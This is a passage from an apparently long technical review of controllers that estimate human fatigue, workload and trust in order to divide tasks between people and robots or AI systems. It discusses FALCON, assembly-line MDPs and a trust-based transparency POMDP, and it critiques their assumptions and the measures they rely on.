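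The controller also assumes that anyone blocking the robot moves by the next step, that unloading takes at most two attempts, and that the backlog never stays the same for long. Under these assumptions, synthesis took less than five seconds. The team ran the controller on a real robot for 30 minutes, during which people stepped into its path and the worker left for three minutes. The specification didn't cover the worker's absence, so the robot waited for the worker to come back. Across the team's tests, the backlog reached 86.7 percent but never went above 87.

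Unlike the effort penalties in shared control, these workload limits are fixed requirements at every step, and the controller can't exceed them to save time. But the software calculated the backlog from the model's formula instead of counting unfinished work. The proof allows the backlog to fall by less than usual, so it would cover a worker who slowed down somewhat, but only if the robot knew the true backlog. A tired worker could fall behind while the formula showed the usual progress, and the robot would bring more work on schedule. Schlossman and colleagues call the worker model a toy and leave fatigue, training and stress to future work. They did not measure productivity or stress, so the experiment shows that the controller follows its specification, but not that the limits of 0 and 87 percent benefit workers or productivity.

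### A driver model learned from a simulation

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, learn the human model automatically from a simulated driver's data instead of writing it by hand. The simulation uses ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that imitates perception, memory and decisions in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. The driver follows another car on a single-lane road and chooses an acceleration based on the time headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's speed.

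ACT-R is too complex for game-solving software, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues approximate it with a much smaller state machine. They build it with the L* algorithm, which feeds the simulated driver sequences of headways and records the responses. If two sequences lead to the same behaviour from then on, the algorithm assigns them to the same state. It then compares the state machine with the simulation on random inputs and adds states where their outputs differ. With four headway levels, the result has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway.

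They put this driver into a timed game, in which both the moves and their timing matter. The controller has three modes. It normally leaves the driver in charge, issues a hint when the headway or the time to collision becomes low, and brakes when either falls below a stricter limit. The software UPPAAL found a strategy that satisfies

¬(follower reaches the leader's position) W (follower reaches its destination)

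where W, "weak until", means that the first part must hold until the second becomes true, if it ever does. The guarantee is therefore that the follower won't reach the car in front before the end of the trip. It doesn't set a minimum gap, and a car that stopped for good would satisfy it. The warning and braking limits are separate rules inside the controller.

The human is also more predictable in this game than in Feng and colleagues' game. The learned driver is deterministic, so the same sequence of headways always produces the same response, and the driver's operating region is a single point. The car in front follows a fixed speed profile. Most of the uncertainty comes from errors in the sensed headway. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest that learning probabilistic or nondeterministic models could capture differences between people.

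Their full method also runs the controller with the original ACT-R driver and, if the car breaks the specification, feeds that run back into the learning algorithm. They have not yet applied this loop in the driving study, and they added the timing by hand. The game assumes that the controller can observe the driver's mental state, but they point out that a real car can't observe most of it. The simulated driver doesn't get tired. Later work on driver alerts models attention directly.

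### The price of caution

Planning for the worst case can make a robot unpleasant to work with. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024) describes robots that become overly pessimistic and treat the person as a competitor. It proposes a stochastic game that makes weaker assumptions about how people intervene but still treats their choices as strategic.

In the drone mission, caution has almost no effect on the plan. The fastest plan is the same whether the software uses road probabilities or the game, and only the promised time differs. If the operator picks the short road immediately, the mission takes five segments either way. In the checkpoint example, however, caution sends the drone round the bypass, with no chance to observe that the operator would have helped.

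A designer can instead minimise regret, which is how much more energy the robot uses than the best plan would have used against the same human behaviour. In *Let's Collaborate* (2022), a robot can build an arch near a person or choose an alternative. If the person interferes, building nearby uses 7 units of energy and the alternative uses 5, so a worst-case planner would choose the alternative. If building nearby uses only 2 units when the person leaves the robot alone, and the alternative still uses 5, the maximum regret is 2 units for building nearby and 3 for the alternative, so a robot that minimises regret builds nearby. The method still needs an energy budget large enough to finish the task against a hostile person.

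*Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) relaxes the worst-case assumption by studying admissible strategies, where "admissible" does not refer to operating regions. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well against every human behaviour and better against some. Admissible strategies can be too optimistic, so the paper recommends those that are also certain to reach the goal.

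A designer can be more cautious about some objectives than others. In the drone mission, guaranteeing that the drone stays out of the zones adds only two segments to the worst case. The finishing time depends heavily on the operator's cooperation, and its worst case is either infinite or rests on an assumed delegation probability. It makes sense to require zone avoidance whatever the operator does and to estimate the finishing time from recorded behaviour, since a wrong estimate would then make the mission late without sending the drone into a zone.

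## Fatigue that grows with each task the controller assigns, 2017 to 2026

In the 2015 drone model, the operator takes a picture at every waypoint, so the controller can reduce the operator's workload only by changing the route. A controller that divides tasks between a person and a machine affects fatigue more directly, because each task it gives the person lowers their accuracy on later tasks, while giving a task to the machine may let them recover. The best assignment for the current task therefore depends on future tasks, so the controller has to plan the whole sequence.

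### Ten cases and a doctor who tires

Suppose a clinic has ten scans to classify, one after another. An AI system is 95 percent accurate on the easy scans, 70 percent on the hard ones and 30 percent on the two hardest. A rested doctor is 95 percent accurate at any difficulty but loses ten percentage points of accuracy with each case. The table compares two ways of dividing the work.

| Case | AI's chance | Every hard case to the doctor | Doctor for the hardest only |
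|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | AI, 95% | AI, 95% |
| 2 | 70% | doctor, 95% | AI, 70% |
| 3 | 95% | AI, 95% | AI, 95% |
| 4 | 70% | doctor, 85% | AI, 70% |
| 5 | 70% | doctor, 75% | AI, 70% |
| 6 | 95% | AI, 95% | AI, 95% |
| 7 | 70% | doctor, 65% | AI, 70% |
| 8 | 30% | doctor, 55% | doctor, 95% |
| 9 | 95% | AI, 95% | AI, 95% |
| 10 | 30% | doctor, 45% | doctor, 85% |
| Expected correct | 7.20 | 8.00 | 8.40 |

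Saving the doctor for the hardest cases gives 0.4 more correct answers overall. On cases 8 and 10 alone, it gives 1.8 correct answers instead of 1.0.

If the doctor also takes case 2, the score gains 25 points on that case and loses 10 on each of the two hardest cases, so the expected total rises to 8.45. Adding case 4 would gain 15 points but lose 20, so three cases is the best workload.

Finding this plan requires looking ahead as well as knowing how tired the doctor is at each moment. A controller that always picks whoever is more accurate on the present case gives the doctor cases 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10, and scores 8.25. It responds to the doctor's fatigue at case 7, but by then the doctor has spent effort on cases that the AI could have handled nearly as well. An MDP avoids this because its state includes the number of cases the doctor has done, and it is solved backwards from the last case.

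If the doctor regains ten points, up to the original 95 percent, whenever the AI takes a case, the ranking reverses. Sending every hard case to the doctor then scores 8.90, and saving the doctor for the hardest scores 8.50. The best plan scores 9.15 by giving the doctor every hard case except case 7, which allows two cases of rest before case 8.

### A worker, a robot and a table of costs

Wu, Hu and Lin (2017), in *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, model a worker and a robot that assemble products together. They build four small models, one each for the product's progress, the robot's condition, the worker's fatigue and the worker's trust in the robot. Fatigue and trust each have three levels, and the robot is either normal or faulty. Multiplying the models together gives an MDP with 54 states.

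Each time the worker acts, fatigue rises by one level with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. A fresh worker who does everything reaches the highest level after three or four actions on average. When the robot acts, the worker is idle and fatigue falls by one level with a similar probability. If the robot breaks down, the worker has to repair it, which is also tiring, so letting the robot work may tire the worker instead of providing rest.

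The controller aims to minimise the average cost per finished product. Every assembly step costs 0.7, whoever does it, and fatigue and trust add further costs. The table below totals these extra costs for a single step, using whichever of the two robot actions costs less.

| Worker's fatigue | Worker does the step | Robot does it, trust high | Robot does it, trust medium | Robot does it, trust low |
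|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.030 | 0.333 | 0.473 | 0.603 |
| Medium | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.273 | 0.403 |
| High | 0.300 | 0.063 | 0.203 | 0.333 |

Wu and colleagues penalise boredom as heavily as overwork, assigning a penalty of 0.3 to both an idle fresh worker and a busy tired one. On these figures, choosing the robot gives a lower penalty than choosing the worker only when the worker is very tired and trusts the robot at least moderately. If trust is low, the penalty for the step is slightly lower with the very tired worker. The optimal policy may still differ from the table, because it also takes into account how each choice changes fatigue and trust in later steps.

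Wu and colleagues chose these numbers for the example and write that a real cost table would need ratings from workers and a detailed analysis of the task. The choice matters because fatigue affects the case study only through this table. An exhausted worker completes every step as reliably as a fresh one, so the controller protects the worker only to the extent that the table penalizes fatigue.

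The specification is a fixed requirement:

□◇ finished ∧ □(faulty → X normal)

Here X means "at the next step". The line must keep finishing products forever, and someone must repair any breakdown immediately, since a long fault might damage the robot permanently. The formula does not include fatigue, but a designer who wanted an absolute limit on it could add one, for example by forbidding another assembly step for a worker at the highest fatigue level.

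The controller estimates the initially unknown probabilities by counting outcomes. If fatigue rises after 55 of 100 repetitions of an action, the estimate is 0.55. The algorithm repeats each action in each relevant state until its estimates are precise enough, then computes a policy for the estimated model. Wu and colleagues prove that the cost of this policy is within 3ε of the best possible, with the designer choosing both ε and the confidence level of the guarantee.

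In the case study ε is 0.35, so the guarantee allows a cost 1.05 above the optimum, which is only 1.128 per product. The learned policy does far better than that, with a cost of 1.134, and differs from the optimal policy in a single action. But learning took 812,872 assembly cycles. Simulating them took 206 seconds, whereas a real line that finished one product a minute would need nearly seven working years of 2,000 hours each. For much of that time, the algorithm would assign tasks to see what happened, including tasks for a worker who was already exhausted.

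Wu and colleagues also assume that the controller can observe fatigue and trust perfectly, which they name as the main limitation of the approach.

### A patient who follows a robot

*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) treats fatigue as a quantity that changes continuously. In its scenario, a mobile robot leads a newly registered patient along a hospital corridor, and the patient could collapse from exhaustion while the robot is still moving.

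Fatigue F runs from 0, fully rested, to 1, exhausted. During a walk of t seconds that begins fully rested, and during a rest of t seconds that begins exhausted, it follows

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) while walking
F(t) = e^(−μt) while resting

Lestingi and colleagues assume a rate of 0.005 per second for both λ and μ. Fatigue then reaches 0.78 after five minutes of walking, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after fifteen, and they treat 0.99 as exhaustion. The equations come from earlier work on rest breaks in industry, and no patients took part in the study.

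They check the model with Uppaal SMC, a statistical model checker that runs many random simulations of limited length and estimates how often an event occurs, so it gives a range of likely probabilities rather than a proof. The robot in the model starts, stops and recharges at random moments, without regard to the patient. The estimated probability that the patient passes out while the robot moves is negligible in the first five minutes and exceeds 90 percent after two hours. In one simulated journey, the patient collapses after about 5,000 seconds, at the end of a nonstop 16-minute walk.

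The two-hour figure is less alarming than it looks. For almost any choice of rates, a robot that ignores fatigue will eventually happen to walk for fifteen minutes without stopping. The probability therefore rises towards 1 over time, and the rates determine how quickly.

Lestingi and colleagues then propose that a future controller stop the robot when the patient becomes too tired and move it again once the patient has rested. With limits of 0.7 for stopping and 0.3 for starting again, the patient would walk for 2.8 minutes, covering about 110 metres at the model's speed of 65 centimetres per second, and then rest for 2.8 minutes. Exhaustion would be impossible within the model. Like the utilisation threshold for queues, the rule is simple and makes safety a requirement instead of one objective among several.

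However, the limits need to be chosen carefully, because in these equations a patient tires more slowly and recovers more quickly as fatigue rises. When λ and μ are equal, a patient kept at a fatigue of about 0.5 can walk half the time, and one kept at about 0.9 can walk 90 percent of the time. A controller that minimised the journey time would therefore keep the patient as close to exhaustion as the limit allowed.

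The robot would also need to know how tired the patient is. Lestingi and colleagues suggest watching the distance between robot and patient, since a patient who falls behind is probably struggling. A wearable device that measures heart rate is another possibility. Their model cannot test the distance idea, because its patient walks at a constant speed until collapse and so never falls behind. They present the rule as a next step and did not build the controller in this study.

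### Learning when to hand over a case

The doctor in the ten-case example resembles the human in *learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning in which an AI system either classifies a case itself or passes it to an expert. Most such methods assume that the expert's accuracy is constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, which presents a method called FALCON. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when a typical day has 50.

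The human's accuracy depends on ρ, the number of cases the human has handled in the session. It rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (ρ/ρ_peak)² up to the peak
w(ρ) = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid))) after it

ρ_peak is the workload at which accuracy is highest, ρ_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90 percent, reaches 100 percent after 10 cases and is still 98 percent after 50. It then falls to 85 percent after 75 cases and 72 percent after 100, close to its floor of 70 percent.

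The two pieces of the accuracy curve don't always meet. In the 100-case sessions that Zhang and colleagues use for three of their datasets, some permitted settings make accuracy drop from 95 to 85 percent between one case and the next at the peak.

The problem is a constrained MDP. Its state consists of the current image and ρ, and its two actions are "AI" and "human". Each choice of "human" adds 1 to ρ, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. The human's expected share of the cases must stay between a lower and an upper limit. To make the AI handle about 40 percent of cases, for instance, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55 and 65 percent, which is 110 to 130 cases in a session of 200. The expert described above would be about 71 percent accurate by the end of such a session.

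These limits therefore bound the amount of human work in a session and are unrelated to when the human becomes tired. The lower limit can even require the controller to give the human cases that the AI would handle better. As usual in a constrained MDP, both limits apply to the average, so a single session can exceed the upper one. A strict cap would be easy to add, since ρ is already part of the state.

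A neural network learns the policy by trial and error, using PPO-Lagrangian, a method that changes the policy in small steps and adjusts two penalties during training. If the policy hands over too many cases, one penalty rises until the share falls back below the upper limit. The other penalty enforces the lower limit in the same way. Each simulated session uses a new simulated human, drawn at random. On one dataset, that person's accuracy starts at 70 to 90 percent, peaks at 80 to 100 and ends at 40 to 50. The policy thus learns to work with a range of people and needs no data from the person it will eventually work with. But training provides no proof about the finished policy, so FALCON is not controller synthesis in the strict sense.

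Zhang and colleagues tested it on four sets of images: everyday objects (CIFAR-100), colon tissue (Chaoyang), photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) and microscope images of collagen fibres (MiceBone). They compared it with four other methods at every division of labour, from all-human to all-AI. The scores below are roughly the average percentage accuracy across those divisions. The last three rows use CIFAR-100 with particular kinds of expert and no retraining.

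| Test | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Expert who hardly tires | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Expert with normal fatigue | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Expert who tires rapidly | 71.7 | 67.5 |

FALCON outperformed the other methods in every comparison, by about one to five points. Its lead shrank to 0.8 points when every method could train on the expert who hardly tires. Dividing the work between human and AI was better than using either alone when the experts tired, but not with the expert who hardly tires.

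It is less clear that the lead comes from managing fatigue. In the simulation, the human's chance of being right depends on ρ and not on the image. A human who handles 80 cases in a session will therefore get the same number right on average, regardless of which cases they are or when they arrive. For any fixed number of cases, the best plan is to hand over those the AI is most likely to get wrong, as if the human never tired. Fatigue affects only how many cases to hand over, and in these comparisons the limits largely determine that number.

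At equal workloads, FALCON's lead must come from a better choice of cases, a more even division of work between sessions, or differences in the AI classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested one of the other methods with the same kind of memory as FALCON but with ordinary training. It improved when the human had few cases and got worse when the human had many. This suggests that FALCON's lead comes from its training method, but doesn't show which of the three effects is responsible.

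### Simulated experts and one real curve

Zhang and colleagues did not test FALCON with people. The closest they came to human data was a curve from a 1997 paper on mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall, the share of true cases they detected, fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 films. They applied this curve to a simulated expert classifying the colon images, and FALCON again did best.

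The real curve is much flatter than most of the simulated ones. The radiologists' recall fell by 12 points, while the simulated experts for the colon images fall from a peak of 90 to 100 percent to a floor of 60 to 70, a loss of 20 to 40 points. The radiologists also had no warm-up phase. As the table suggests, a smaller decline leaves less to gain. Recall ignores false alarms, so we can't tell from the curve whether the radiologists lost sensitivity or became more reluctant to say "yes".

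The lack of recovery within a session is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues assume that such recovery is negligible and that a night's sleep restores the human completely. They say this isolates the effect of the controller's own decisions, which is a reasonable way to start. But, as in the 2015 drone model, breaks then have no benefit, so the policy has no reason to group the AI's cases to give the human a rest. Including recovery reversed the ranking of the two plans in the ten-case example.

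In counting cases, Zhang and colleagues also assume that every case is equally tiring, which they name as a limitation, and that cases the AI handles cause no fatigue. But someone waiting at a screen for the next difficult image is still on watch, so the vigilance decrement still applies.

### Giving the heavy work to a robot

In factories, fatigue is often muscular, and researchers have tested some controllers that account for it on people. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews these methods. One system starts from the fastest schedule and estimates the worker's energy use from motion tracking. If fatigue passes a safe limit, the system moves tasks to the robot, then returns them when the worker has recovered. Another gives each task a penalty based on the worker's posture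 and how long the worker has held it. When a job cannot be split into tasks, such as moving an object together, the robot can start by following the person and contribute more force as sensors on the person's shoulder muscles detect signs of fatigue.

*A human digital twin approach for fatigue-aware task planning* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a controller on the assembly of desktop computers with parts weighing up to 3 kilograms. Nine motion sensors on the upper body feed a neural network that estimates the force in each muscle. A formula then converts force into fatigue, v. When the force is above a threshold, fatigue rises at a rate proportional to (1 − v) times the force, and when it is below the threshold, fatigue falls at a rate proportional to v. Of the tasks available at each moment, the planner gives the robot the one that would tire the worker most and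 the worker the one that would tire them least. Fatigue is calculated separately for each muscle, so a worker with a tired shoulder can still get a task that mainly uses the forearm.

Twelve people each assembled eight computers with this planner and eight with one that assigned tasks at random. The order was random, and participants did not know which planner they were using. They reported significantly less exertion with the fatigue-aware planner (p = 0.0049).

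Random assignment is a weak baseline, though. A worker who left the heaviest parts to the robot might do as well, but You and colleagues did not test that. They also measured how tired people felt, not how many mistakes they made or how fast they worked. The planner considers only the tasks available now, so it can't save a worker's arm for a demanding task later. The controller in the ten-case example had the same limitation, since it picked whoever was better at the moment.

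The fatigue estimate combines measurements and assumptions. The sensors measure movement directly. The network learned muscle forces from a biomechanical simulation, and no one measured them. Each muscle's resistance to fatigue comes from published endurance times, and You and colleagues set the recovery coefficient to 0.5 for every muscle and person.

Results from 2026 are mixed for skin sensors that record the electrical activity of muscles, a seemingly more direct measure of fatigue. *Estimating Human Muscular Fatigue* (2026) notes that an earlier measure for moving muscles gave inconsistent results between people, and *Multimuscle Surface-EMG Characterization of Upper-Limb Fatigue During Repetitive Haptic Interaction* cites studies in which the performance of such measures depends on the task. In *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation*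 (2026), people lifted loads with a powered suit. From one lift to the next, their feeling of fatigue changed with the weight of the load and had no significant link to the recorded muscle activity.

A controller can also fail to respond when fatigue is obvious. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (2026), nine people moved a cup with a robot meant to help more as their arms weakened. Their movements became significantly less accurate after they tired. The robot's estimate of their strength fell and its assistance rose, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.33 and 0.49). With nine people, the study may have been too small to detect a real change, or there may have been none.

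People may also object to the assignments. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino et al. (2026) note that workers readily accept losing a heavy lift to the robot, but can be frustrated when a system steers them from the task they wanted to one that is about as strenuous. In their system, the worker chooses freely and the robot picks from what remains. You et al. told participants to follow every prompt, and the 2017 and 2026 models likewise do not include workers who refuse assignments. If a worker ignores the plan, their fatigue will differ from what the controller has calculated.

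### Data from real operators

The three models make incompatible assumptions about rest. In the assembly model, fatigue falls in random steps; in the care-robot model, it falls exponentially; and in FALCON, it doesn't fall until the next day. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (Wang, Xiao and Mueller, 2026) provides data that can help choose between them. Sixteen people built wooden wall panels while counting backwards in sevens, and regularly searched a screen for targets. Each person completed two sessions of 60 minutes' work and 30 minutes' rest, one with a robot's help and one without. They rated their mental and physical strain every six minutes during work and every three minutes during rest.

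Recovery was clearly exponential, fast at first and then slower. An exponential curve fitted mental strain better than a straight line for all 16 people in the first rest period and for 15 of them in the second. During work, neither shape was clearly better, and Wang and colleagues chose a straight line for mental strain. People also differed widely. These results give some support to the care-robot model's recovery equation and less to its equation for the build-up of fatigue. FALCON's assumption of no recovery within a session looks wrong for work of this kind.

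However, these are ratings of effort, which Wang and colleagues are careful not to call fatigue. How tired someone feels may not match how accurately they classify scans. A controller like FALCON needs accuracy measured on cases with known answers, after different amounts of work and rest. The experimenter would have to assign workloads at random, since otherwise differences in skill could be mistaken for effects of workload, as in the queue studies. The cases would need to vary in difficulty to show whether hard ones are more tiring and whether fatigue reduces accuracy more on hard cases than on easy ones. The study should also count misses and false alarms separately, and include periods in which the operator only waits while the AI works.

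Measuring how fatigue affects one operator's accuracy takes a lot of data. To distinguish 90 percent accuracy from 80 percent at the usual standards of statistical confidence, an experimenter needs about 200 cases at each level of fatigue. If each session supplies 20 cases per level, one operator needs ten sessions, and more to measure recovery after breaks of different lengths. Zhang and colleagues avoid collecting this much data by training on a wide range of simulated people, but that works only if real people fall inside the range.

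The most direct test of fatigue-aware planning would compare it with a simple rule that gives the operator the same number of cases, chosen only by how unsure the AI is. In FALCON's simulation, no policy can beat that rule at a fixed workload if the AI's confidence is reliable. Timing could also matter with real operators, who recover during breaks and may find some cases more tiring than others.

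## Workload that must be estimated from behaviour, from 2020

The 2017 assembly-line controller takes the worker's fatigue and trust as exact inputs, but no sensor can supply them. Only the effects of workload can be observed, such as a slow answer, a pause or a faster heartbeat, and each of these also has other causes. A controller that responds to workload therefore has to estimate it from these signs and allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong.

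*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) uses a POMDP to estimate workload from behaviour. Unlike most of the models described so far, this one takes its human parameters from an experiment.

### A robot scout and a choice of armour

The experiment is an online game. In each mission, the participant searches 15 buildings as fast as possible, and each building is equally likely to contain gunmen or be empty. Before going in, the participant chooses light or heavy armour. Light armour makes the search quicker, but anyone who wears it and meets gunmen is injured and needs 20 seconds to recover.

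| | Building empty | Gunmen inside |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 s | 23 s |
| Heavy armour | 7 s | 7 s |

A robot surveyed each building first and recommended one or the other. It was right 70 percent of the time, and its errors were equally likely to be false alarms or misses. Participants did not know how often it was wrong.

The controller decides how much the robot explains, which Akash and colleagues call transparency. At the low level, the robot reports whether it found gunmen and recommends which armour to wear. The medium level adds a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor detected, and the high level also adds seven thermal images from inside the building.

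Given the times in the table, the robot's recommendation alone doesn't help participants finish faster. When the robot recommends light armour, following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for heavy armour. Over 15 buildings, always obeying the robot takes 120 seconds on average, always wearing heavy armour takes 105, and always choosing correctly takes 75. To average less than 105 seconds, participants need more information, such as the thermal images.

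Akash and colleagues had 221 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, play three missions each, one at each level of transparency. They excluded 25 people who took more than about 40 seconds over an answer, leaving 196 people and 8,820 decisions.

### Two hidden states

In the model, trust and workload are each either low or high, and the controller observes neither. After each decision, it observes whether the person followed the recommendation and how long they took to answer.

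Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only compliance and workload affects only response time, so they can fit two small models with less data than one large model would need. The assumption fails if, for instance, someone who distrusts the robot studies the images for longer. The delay would then raise the workload estimate but leave the trust estimate unchanged. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other.

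The chance of moving from one state to another depends on the current recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency. The controller can set only the level of transparency.

In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows the recommendation 97.9 percent of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it 99.7 percent of the time. One response therefore almost reveals the person's level of trust, and "trust" in this model means little more than a tendency to agree with the recommendation.

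Workload is harder to infer because response times under low and high workload overlap. They average 0.70 seconds under low workload and 2.97 seconds under high. An answer that takes less than about 1.19 seconds is more likely under low workload, but about 15 percent of answers under low workload take longer than that, and 19 percent of answers under high workload take less.

More information usually makes a person more likely to go from low to high workload. When workload is already high, however, a medium level of information is better than a low level at reducing it. Akash and colleagues suggest that too little information confuses people. Recommending light armour, the riskier choice, also tends to raise workload.

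### Updating on a slow answer

After taking action a and seeing observation o, the controller updates its belief, b, about the hidden states:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o given s′) × Σ p(s′ given s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over the old states s, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The sum predicts how the person's state has changed, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using the answer.

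Suppose that the probability of high workload is 40 percent when the robot presents its next report. Suppose also, since the numbers here are only for illustration, that high workload persists with probability 0.8 and low workload becomes high with probability 0.3. The predicted probability is then

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50

The person takes three seconds to answer. At three seconds, the height of the fitted curve is 0.162 for high workload and 0.0053 for low, so the answer is about 31 times as likely under high workload. The corrected probability is

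(0.50 × 0.162) / (0.50 × 0.162 + 0.50 × 0.0053) = 0.97

If the next answer takes only 0.6 seconds, the prediction step first lowers the probability to 78 percent, and the quick answer then lowers it to 35 percent.

The arithmetic is sound, but it uses the same two curves for everyone. With the same illustrative numbers, if a careful person takes two seconds over every answer, relaxed or not, the estimated probability of high workload stays at about 94 percent for as long as they play. A tired person would also answer slowly, and the model has no state for fatigue. Akash and colleagues kept the sessions short to avoid fatigue, so their data could not have shown how to distinguish it from workload.

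### What the reward weights traded

An exact solution to a POMDP can take too long to compute, so Akash and colleagues use an approximation called Q-MDP. It calculates the value of each action in each state as if the states were visible, then averages those values, weighted by the belief. In effect, it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so the controller never picks an action to learn more about the person.

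Each policy minimises a weighted sum of two kinds of time:

ζ × (time lost to the armour choice) + (1 − ζ) × (time spent deciding)

Later buildings count for less, with the fifteenth counting for about 40 percent as much as the first. Apart from that discount, a weight of ζ = 0.50 minimises the length of the mission. With ζ = 0.91, a second lost to the armour choice counts as much as 10 seconds of thinking, and with ζ = 0.95 it counts as much as 19. In the fitted model, high workload adds 2.27 seconds of thinking per building. Avoiding that delay is worth up to 2.27 seconds of search time at ζ = 0.50, but only 0.12 seconds at ζ = 0.95.

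Workload affects the controller's decisions only by slowing people down. If someone strains harder to keep answering quickly, the extra strain adds no penalty. An injury counts as 20 seconds of delay, and there is no limit on either injury or workload.

With ζ = 0.50, the controller mostly chooses medium transparency and never chooses high. With the two larger weights, it shows the thermal images when trust is very likely to be high, to stop people from following bad advice.

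The formula for time lost to the choice of armour probably undervalues those images. It assumes that people are equally likely to agree with the robot whether it is right or wrong, so when the robot recommends light armour, a trusting person loses 8.96 seconds on average and a distrustful one loses 7.01, whatever the screen shows. The model includes that the images make people disagree more often, but not that they help people disagree when the robot is wrong. The lowest expected loss in the model is therefore about 7 seconds per building, the same as always wearing heavy armour, while a person who read the images perfectly would average 5.

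### Three policies against fixed designs

Akash and colleagues tested the policies on new participants in the same game. In one study, 100 people each played one mission with ζ = 0.50, one with ζ = 0.95 and one with fixed high transparency. In the other, 97 people played missions with ζ = 0.91, with fixed medium transparency and with fixed high transparency.

Among the fixed designs, high transparency led to the best armour choices but the slowest answers, and low transparency led to the worst choices. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, and they came closer to high transparency as ζ rose. The policy with ζ = 0.91 led to better armour choices than fixed medium transparency, but people took longer to answer. The differences among the designs were highly significant on both measures.

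A designer can therefore use the weight to choose a compromise between speed and accuracy. It is less clear that estimating each person's state contributed anything, because keeping transparency fixed at medium or picking its level at random also gives a compromise. To isolate the benefit of the estimate, an experimenter could compare each policy with a random one that shows each level as often as that policy does.

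In the data used to fit the model, transparency stayed the same throughout each mission, while the tested policies sometimes changed it from one building to the next. Akash and colleagues note that these changes might themselves affect trust and workload.

Some later controllers still skip the estimation step. In their review, Lagomarsino and colleagues describe a system that uses a workload model when dividing tasks between a person and a robot, but assumes it can observe the person's previous level of trust perfectly.

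### What questionnaires, response times and heartbeats measure

Akash and colleagues infer workload from response time because earlier studies found that the two rise together. Some of those studies measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the questionnaire from the joystick study above. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes how Hart and Staveland built it from ratings of ten factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The final version covers six factors: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Originally, people also weighted the factors by comparing them in pairs, but most researchers now average or add the six ratings.

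A person can't fill in six scales between one building and the next, so the questionnaire is of little use for real-time control. It is still the usual yardstick for other measures, and critics doubt that it is a good one. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, review the objections:

- A score of 80 doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60, because ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises.
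- It is unclear how far a rating reflects the peak, the average or the total load over a task.
- People may rate their workload as higher because they did badly, so a high score after a failed mission can be a result of the failure.
- In two studies, people who did nothing but wait gave average scores of 12.0 and 14.8 out of 100.

Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment with the NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire. They found little evidence that the two agreed, or that either was sensitive enough for typical computer tasks. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) object to the index's arithmetic because of the kind of measurement its ratings are. Humphrey also co-authored the 2015 drone model.

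The alternatives have problems of their own, several of which Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, list.

| Measure | When a controller could have it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | After the task | Unclear what a score reflects |
| Speed or errors on the task itself | After every decision | Extra effort can hide a heavy load |
| Response time to an added signal | Throughout | The added task raises the load |
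| Eye, heart or brain signals | Continuously | Special equipment, and no agreement on the most reliable signal |

The measures also often fail to change together when an experimenter makes a task harder. If workload were a single hidden quantity, they should change together. De Winter's *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014) describes another view, in which ideas such as workload do not reflect an empirical reality and are useful only if they predict something.

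That view suits the armour game, where the hidden state only has to predict how long the next answer will take, but not a limit meant to protect the operator. If the measures disagree, a controller could keep response times short while the operator's heart rate or reported effort kept rising, and the designer would have to decide which measure to limit.

*A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) measures workload by questionnaire and reports it separately from how control is divided between operator and robot. This avoids assuming that a person who steers less has less to do. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (2026), people controlled a robot remotely in four tasks. In one task, they spent significantly more of the time giving no commands and rated the mental demand significantly higher.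 Pauses might therefore indicate workload without extra sensors. The study recommends modelling the operator's workload during the interaction as a next step.

### Forecasting the questionnaire with simulated people

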